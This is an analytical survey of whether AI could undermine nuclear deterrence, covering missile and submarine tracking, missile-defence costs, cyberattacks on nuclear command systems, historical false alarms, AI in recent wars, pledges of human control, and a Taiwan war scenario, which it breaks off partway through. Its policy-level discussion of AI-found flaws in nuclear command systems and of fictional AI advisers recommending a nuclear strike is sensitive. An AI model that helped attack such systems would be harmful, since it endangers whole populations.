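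The other option is to send the missile the target's new position in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once released, about 10 minutes after launch. Perfect tracking would therefore be of limited use until the attacker built a new generation of missiles.

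Tracking is far from perfect. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that a camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but from orbit it needs a lot of power or a large antenna. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 large radar satellites. The fleet would have cost $66–95 billion over 20 years and produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each.

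Commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million, but each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of those large satellites would have, so the cost of surveying a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still expect that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

The attacker then has to distinguish the launchers from other vehicles. If there are around a million other vehicles per launcher, software that mistakes only 0.01 per cent of them for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. There would be far fewer false targets if the software could first rule out everything except large trucks, but a defender can disguise launchers as common trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle was outwardly identical to an ordinary articulated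 lorry.

Recognition software can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. In 2021 the US Air Force tested a program that had learned to spot a missile from an oblique angle. When the data came from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, but better software does not stop a defender from keeping its best disguises out of sight until a war.

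Such a surprise occurred in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused American Patriot interceptors until engineers had made eleven changes to the software. An attacker attempting a nuclear first strike would have no time to make such corrections.

Lieber and Press illustrated the danger to mobile missiles by mapping how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch. As Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) objects that such studies assume the defender handles its missiles badly. In his model of tracking with several kinds of sensor, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today.

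*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007), an earlier study of China's DF-31 missile, is less reassuring. It found that fairly simple countermeasures might defeat a proposed American radar network, but that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that AI will end mutual deterrence. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they stressed that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A defender can hang netting over roads, build fake launchers or drive its trucks faster. In the example above, doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area that the attacker has to search or destroy.

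Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could build sensors, missiles and defences so cheaply that its rivals could not keep up. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he adds that an attacker could avoid most of the search by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker would then face fixed targets on land and only a few submarines at sea.

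A state has the least reason to attempt such a strike in peacetime, and by the time a crisis gives it a reason, the rival's mobile launchers may already have left their bases. The most dangerous period may be after a crisis begins but before the launchers leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to see a rival preparing to disperse its missiles could give an attacker an incentive to strike before the missiles move. That incentive would damage crisis stability even if nobody could track a launcher on the road.

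### Submarines

Radar waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping adds to the background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

Pimpale thinks that large fleets of satellites could expose missile submarines, using radar to detect their wakes on the surface and lasers to see through the water to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that the radar would struggle. A fast submarine close to the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, and a missile submarine on patrol can usually go slowly. Pimpale accepts that satellites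 would provide only occasional sightings and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines from there.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine because its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive reaches only 10 times as far. Conventional sensors can detect a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that quantum sensors might extend this to a few kilometres, and to perhaps 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit, if engineers could filter out natural fluctuations that are far stronger than the signal. AI might help with the filtering, but the signal would still weaken with the cube of the distance.

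American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. If a sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, watching this whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater drones. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel 220 kilometres between scans.

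The task may be easier than these numbers suggest, because an attacker need not search the whole ocean. It can wait outside a port or in a narrow passage and follow each submarine as it leaves. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

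Ludvik replies that the Cold War record shows only how vulnerable submarines were at the time. Russian and Chinese submarines also generally stay closer to home than American ones, which makes the search area smaller but puts it within reach of Russian and Chinese navies and sensors.

Few submarines are at sea at any time, so failing to sink even one matters a great deal. Suppose a rival has four on patrol and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, which would be remarkable. There would still be a 34 per cent chance that at least one survived, and Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

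### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences can tolerate some surviving enemy warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the chance that each one hits its target at 55 per cent. If five enemy warheads survived and the United States fired four interceptors at each, each warhead would have a 4 per cent chance of getting through, assuming that interceptors fail independently. The United States would then have an 81 per cent chance of stopping all five.

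If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defenders cannot tell from warheads, there are 55 objects and only 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all five warheads falls below 2 per cent. AI could improve these odds by learning to tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from the missile tests that rivals allow the defenders to observe, and rivals could stage those tests to mislead them. A single surviving submarine with 200 warheads would overwhelm the system even without decoys.

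Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number is so high because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a small share are near any launch site at a given moment. The interceptors would have to hit a missile during the 3 to 5 minutes when its engines are burning, or hit its warheads later in space. The other side can respond with weapons that spend little time in space. Hypersonic gliders, for example, travel at an altitude of 40 to 50 kilometres, and the interceptors that the United States uses to protect large areas cannot engage anything below about 100 kilometres.

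Whether anyone could afford such a system depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the Cold War analysts' term for how much one side has to spend to cancel out each extra weapon the other side builds. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building interceptors loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, that side would win.

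That illustration assumes a hundredfold reduction, but in the same article Pimpale predicts a reduction of about tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal. His evidence does not easily support even a tenfold reduction. He examined the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

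Pimpale's partial answer is that component prices also include the cost of a lot of engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on this work could be large, but two companies' accounts are not enough to show how far they would extend across a weapons programme.

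### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker who cannot destroy every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's nuclear command system (NC3). A cyberattack that delayed the order, without permanently disabling the system, could give the attacker time to destroy launchers and submarines that would otherwise have fired.

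Such systems have had real weaknesses. In the 1990s the US Department of Defense discovered an electronic back door through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines, a flaw that might have caused a nuclear strike instead of preventing one.

AI can now search for such flaws. Pimpale points to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds weaknesses in software. He thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but argues that flaws found this way could help an attacker confuse or delay it, or make its owner trust it less.

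Skill at finding flaws in ordinary software may not carry over to nuclear forces. NC3 systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks, as Winter-Levy points out, and some backups use different software or radio frequencies. An attacker would have to keep its access secret and then disable enough of these systems at the same moment.

The attacker also could not practise on the real target. A trial run on a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of an attack, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Fetter and Sankaran see similar limits in the cyberattacks of the war in Ukraine. Just before the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled satellite modems to try to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine fought on. More than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems during the war were less sophisticated, which suggests that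 the best attacks may work only once, against a victim who does not expect them.

Silencing the leadership may also fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for a captain who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

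Better hacking could harm stability even if it doesn't enable a disarming strike. A government that finds an intruder in a military network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Even if it finds no intruder, it cannot be sure that none is there. Either doubt could encourage it to launch earlier or to give more officers the authority to fire. Wargames offer some evidence on how people react to such weaknesses.

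### How big a lead, and how many survivors?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with Pimpale that a sudden enough advance in AI could leave a country vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. Pimpale estimates that an attacker with a large enough lead would take two to five years to build what it needed, and he expects the attacker to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. He assumed that AI would not complete software tasks lasting several days until the early 2030s. Models already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI may advance faster than his timetable, though factories, rocket launches and weapons tests may not. He concedes that experiments will eventually limit the pace.

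Winter-Levy also distinguishes between advances a rival can see and those it can't. Better software for analysing existing satellite images could appear overnight without outsiders noticing, whereas thousands of interceptors or ocean sensors would be visible for years. This weakens the case for a surprise disarming strike, because the software would help an attacker find weapons but would not provide the missile defences needed to stop any that survived. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, though he admits a single spy could ruin the plan.

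The sharpest disagreement is over how much retaliation a leader would accept. The podcast summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) argues that even a 95 per cent effective strike would not change the stakes, since the remaining 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast harm. Most academic specialists hold similar views. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation" instead, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing twenty.

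The choice between these views can matter more than any sensor. In the example of 100 launchers, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the attacker has a 0.6 per cent chance of leaving no survivors. If it accepts up to five survivors, its chance of success is 62 per cent. States can also be unwilling to attack for other reasons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to have found every Chinese weapon.

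### Which inputs drive the answer

| Input | Why it matters | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Alert level | It determines whether launchers are in known garrisons or on the road | Peacetime habits in outline, but not detailed crisis plans |
| Submarine detection | One missed submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country | The Cold War record, but little about current performance |
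| Time from last sighting to impact | The area to attack grows with its square | Missile flight times, but not how fast militaries process and pass on data |
| Links between failures | They can turn a hopeless attack into a likely success, or one error into total failure | Very little, and the attacker may not know either |
| Weaknesses in NC3 | They could delay retaliation | A few old cases; owners hide the flaws they know and miss others |
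| Acceptable retaliation | It defines success | Doctrine, but not what a particular leader would decide |

Published calculations are therefore better at showing how the difficulty grows than at predicting whether a particular strike would work. Readers can check for themselves that doubling a truck's speed quadruples the search area. But whether a US strike on Russia would work depends partly on how often the US Navy finds Russian submarines, which only a few officials know, and on what Russia would do differently in a war, which even those officials do not know.

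Rivals face the same secrecy and have reason to assume the worst. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) observes that a country can offset better tracking by building more nuclear weapons. It can also put its missiles on higher alert or take greater risks with automation, which Horowitz expects of states that doubt their second-strike capability. Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about whether a disarming strike will become possible, but both expect fear of one to lead countries to build larger arsenals and operate them more dangerously.

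## The operational record: false alarms, automation failures and AI in recent conflicts

A government that fears a disarming strike depends on its warning system to detect one. Such systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft. Writers on AI and nuclear risk often cite an American alarm in 1979, a Soviet alarm in 1983, the Soviet Perimeter system and American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Popular accounts of these cases often differ from the documents.

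### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

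Officers then compared the display with the sensors behind it. In an explanation written for President Carter and forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown said that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

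Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified files, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in 1980 that tests had not reproduced the fault and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. It later got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

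Accounts also conflict over how the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but his message was secret and Carter could check what it said.

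The best-known detail is a telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In the version told by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report the launch of 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

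The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better, since that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. Washington time, according to Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another false warning, which reached Odom in October 1979, so memories of several nights may have merged.

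The June alarm had a simpler cause. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat. Officers recognised the error because the numbers changed at random, differed from one command post to another and did not match the sensor data. The false alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the fault.

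Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that nervous officers might have launched the bombers if the same alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such precautions and respond with their own. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

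### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow falsely reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the probable cause of the error to the Sun, a satellite and a missile field in Montana lining up near the autumn equinox, when high clouds probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

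The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov doubted it because he had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles and nothing else confirmed the launches. Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov telephoned his commanders and called the warning a false alarm. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", which may mean only that he did not endorse the warning.

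The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is more doubtful. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, several higher command centres would have examined it, and the Soviet leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. In 2000, however, he and his co-authors had called the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, so his call took courage either way, but the case is poor evidence that one man's judgement kept a faulty computer from starting a nuclear war.

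His reasoning would also have failed in other circumstances. Five missiles could have been a real attempt to kill the Soviet leaders, and the false American display of 1979 showed hundreds of missiles, so it would have passed his test for a real attack. In both countries, the more dependable safeguard was a second kind of sensor, which detected no missiles.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet system, allowed retaliation without the leadership if nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leaders had ceased, according to the National Security Archive. A few officers deep underground could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles still in their silos.

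Sources disagree about whether Perimeter ever worked without those officers. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground and so a weak source, says the original design was fully automatic. The National Security Archive, relying on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, calls the system semi-automatic but says that only Russian declassification can settle how it developed. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

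According to HFUnderground, Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, saw the system as a buffer against hasty decisions. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was uneasy that the system was so automated and left launch orders to so few people. Their views concern different moments, because Perimeter may make a mistaken launch less likely before any bomb has exploded but more likely afterwards, for example if a nuclear accident coincided with a communications failure. Perimeter has never had to respond to a real attack, so experience cannot show which effect is larger.

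### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide before they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad and that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

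On 2 April, interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre explains that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready and hit a US Navy fighter. Between these two incidents, a friendly Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot feared he was about to be fired on and destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

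The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a war where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone.

### From written rules to trained models

None of these cases involved machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. NORAD's screens displayed the output of a test program in 1979 and of a broken chip in 1980. The Soviet satellite computer and the Patriot batteries compared signals with criteria that engineers had written.

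Engineers can find and change a bad criterion in conventional software. After 1983 the Soviet Union modified its software and apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from another angle. A trained model usually has no single line to correct, so its developers must retrain it and test whether the error has gone. This is a difference of degree, because faults in conventional software can also be hard to trace. NORAD's system had over 10 million software instructions, and nobody could reproduce the November 1979 failure in it.

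The human behaviour in these incidents probably carries over to AI systems better than the technical faults do. The Tornado's crew died partly because people with a minute to decide trusted a computer, a tendency that researchers can also measure in experiments. But AI may make errors harder for people to notice. In June 1980, officers spotted the error because the data looked random. A language model that summarised the same data might turn them into a coherent account of an attack and hide the randomness that alerted the officers.

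### What an alarm is worth

When a real attack is extremely unlikely on any given day, nearly all alarms will be false, even if the warning system is very good. The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10 million per day, that the system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and that it detects 99 per cent of real attacks. The probability that an alarm is real is then

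(0.99 × 0.0000001) / (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. The table shows what happens if better software cuts false alarms a hundredfold, and if a crisis makes an attack much more likely.

| Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
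| 1 in 10,000 (crisis) | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 (crisis) | 1 in 1 million | 99% |

The better software would raise a false alarm about once in 2,700 years instead of once in 27, but leaders would have much less reason to doubt a false alarm when one came. In a crisis, their judgement of whether an alarm is real depends mostly on how likely they already thought an attack was, which no sensor can measure. For the very vulnerable forces in Ellsberg's scheme, a 10 per cent suspicion of attack was enough to favour striking first.

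A second sensor can make it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms. Suppose that a radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. In the first row of the table, an alarm that the radar confirmed would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, while one that the radar did not confirm would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance. This works only if the sensors do not make the same mistakes. AI that merges satellite and radar data may catch more errors, but officers also need to see the separate feeds so that they can check the merged assessment.

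American false alarms were far more frequent than in the example. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. GAO lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which includes the president, so human checks had removed every one of these warnings before that point.

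Developers would struggle to prove that new software was as good as the improved system in the table. They would need about 8,200 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in a million per day. They can test the software on old sensor recordings instead, but these contain only conditions that have already occurred. Recordings made before September 1983 might well have lacked the alignment that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm.

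The 99 per cent figure for real attacks would be harder still to verify, because there have been no real attacks to test it against. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could compare a suspected launch with earlier ones, but test flights and space launches do not show how jamming, decoys and explosions would alter sensor readings in a mass attack. Data on how leaders behave are even scarcer. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the small number of nuclear crises pushes developers towards language models, but that the models' advice under the pressure of a crisis is doubtful.

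### Cases that survive because they ended well

People caught the error in every known false alarm of nuclear attack, but this record offers only limited reassurance. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them. Adding GAO's five threat assessment conferences gives twelve serious warnings, none of which led to a launch. If the twelve were independent and equally dangerous, this record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The record may also be biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

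Secrecy distorts the sample as well. The public did not learn of a minor American false alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. Far less is known about Soviet alarms, and even less about Chinese, Indian or Pakistani ones. Petrov's story is famous partly because he lived to tell it and had judged the alarm correctly. An officer who believed a false alarm until a superior corrected him would have had good reason to keep quiet.

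### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025. Su and colleagues report that India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition, and that one strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

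The claim about AI rests on a blog post from a Pakistani think tank, which is weak evidence about the technology inside an Indian missile. The danger doesn't depend on that claim, because a supersonic missile heading for that base would have left Pakistan just as little time with ordinary guidance. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) mentions the strike while warning that AI-guided weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure, but offers no evidence that AI chose the target.

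AI may matter more to what India and Pakistan do next. Su and colleagues think the May 2025 fighting gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to speed up its own response. They also link Pakistan's work on multiple-warhead missiles to India's missile defences, which they say incorporate AI. Such responses would weaken arms race stability even if AI had no effect on the fighting.

In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which Agahi says made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

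Mistaken strikes can happen without AI, so a mistake alone does not show that software picked the target. In 1999, American planners using outdated maps targeted the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the bombing caused a serious crisis between two nuclear powers. AI could make such errors more common if it leaves less time for checking, or less common if it detects outdated maps. The war with Iran offers little evidence about how a nuclear-armed country would respond to such a strike, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

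No public evidence shows that AI changed how either war escalated. Such evidence would have to show what a leader or commander decided, what output the software had given them, and what they would probably have done without it. Governments rarely publish even the decisions.

### AI in nuclear command and control

American early-warning systems are partly automated, and companies are adding machine learning to support them. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project gives software any authority over nuclear weapons.

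Less is known about other countries. China is building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet tied AI directly to these efforts. These networks still matter because a country needs good warning before it can adopt launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. If that is true, a false alarm in China is more dangerous than it was when China planned to absorb an attack first.

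Some American analysts want AI to advise on strategy too. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes models of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how Beijing might respond to an American strike. In his illustration, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, and a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam.

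Peters would treat the output as one input among several and leave every decision to people. He argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But no one could check whether the 10 per cent was accurate, because there are no comparable strikes to test it against. Human planners have the same problem, though their guesses seldom include a precise number that could be mistaken for a measurement.

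### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons:

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, among others | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, in the "Blueprint for Action" of a summit on military AI |
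| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

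None of these political statements is a binding treaty. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. For Russia and India, Su and colleagues can cite mainly experts and retired officers who favour human control. Arms control more broadly is also struggling. In May 2026, a review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

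Governments have also not agreed on what human control means. It can mean that a person must approve each action ("in the loop") or that a person supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"). Even the stricter definition would have permitted some of the worrying cases described above. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot, and the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have taken the final step themselves.

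Promises to take more time and require more evidence before launching would address those cases more directly. For instance, a government could promise never to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor. The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants them to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Doing so would give officers more than a few minutes to find out that an alarm was false.

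## How illustrative scenarios are built

Since no nuclear powers have fought each other in a war using AI, some analysts invent one and work through it step by step. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has published two detailed scenarios about Taiwan. He wrote them to challenge the belief that nuclear-armed rivals can fight a small war with little risk of it turning nuclear. He says they illustrate that risk and do not predict events.

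Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, turned to fiction because statistical models and deterrence theory are poorly suited to studying a technology that has no history. Statistical models of conflict are built on past data and mainly estimate where civil wars may break out, not how a war between states would start or unfold. Deterrence theorists reason from history, but they have no nuclear exchanges to study, and their work on small wars between nuclear powers relies heavily on two pairs of rivals: the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. A fiction writer can place the technology in a crisis and explore what people would do with it.

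Johnson admits that this freedom has drawbacks. Stories about future wars often rest on hypotheses that nobody could disprove. They tend to repeat what security officials in the writer's own country already believe, and they can treat new technology as magic.

### From assumptions to a story

Johnson's scenarios follow a simple recipe:

1. State the assumptions. For his "flash war", tensions over Taiwan rise, the United States and China each see the other's precautions as threats, China expands its nuclear forces until Washington accepts that each country can devastate the other, and both put AI that advises on strategy into their nuclear command systems (NC3).
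2. Fix a hypothesis, here that combining AI with nuclear forces makes unintended nuclear use more likely.
3. Write a chain of events in which each causes the next, using only technology that exists or is in development.
4. Change an assumption or an event and work out whether the ending changes.

Johnson also sets out criteria for a sound scenario. The technology and its use must be technically, politically and operationally feasible. The causes and assumptions must be well defined and consistent, and the hypothesis must be falsifiable and go beyond "all other things being equal". The writer should consider other outcomes and surprise events, and show how early decisions limit later ones.

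Johnson's own stories meet some of these criteria better than others. Extensive footnotes link the weapons to real programmes, such as an Israeli drone swarm that reportedly fought in Gaza in 2021. The evidence for AI in nuclear command is weaker. Johnson quotes a promise of "advanced" decision support from a 2022 American policy document, but he added "including AI-enhanced" himself, in square brackets. Both of his hypotheses also contain a version of the phrase "all things being equal", which is insufficient under his criteria.

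### The 2030 "flash war"

In the months before the war in Johnson's scenario, Washington rushes an AI system into service before testing is finished. The Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS) is supposed to help with logistics, cyber operations, satellites and energy. China responds with its own system, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). On 14 June 2030, a minor accident leads within 85 minutes to a recommendation for a nuclear strike. Each step has at least one point at which somebody could have stopped the sequence, though Johnson doesn't mark these points.

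1. At 06:30, a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel that is gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters. The day before, Taiwan's president hosted a group of American officials. The story assumes that Beijing would treat the loss of a machine as a serious provocation. Either side could have called the other and proposed a joint inquiry.

2. By 06:50, bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have inflamed the dispute past a threshold for action that Beijing set in advance. This assumes that disinformation can spread faster than officials can check it, and that leaders would stick to a preset threshold. They could have waited for a report from their own navy.

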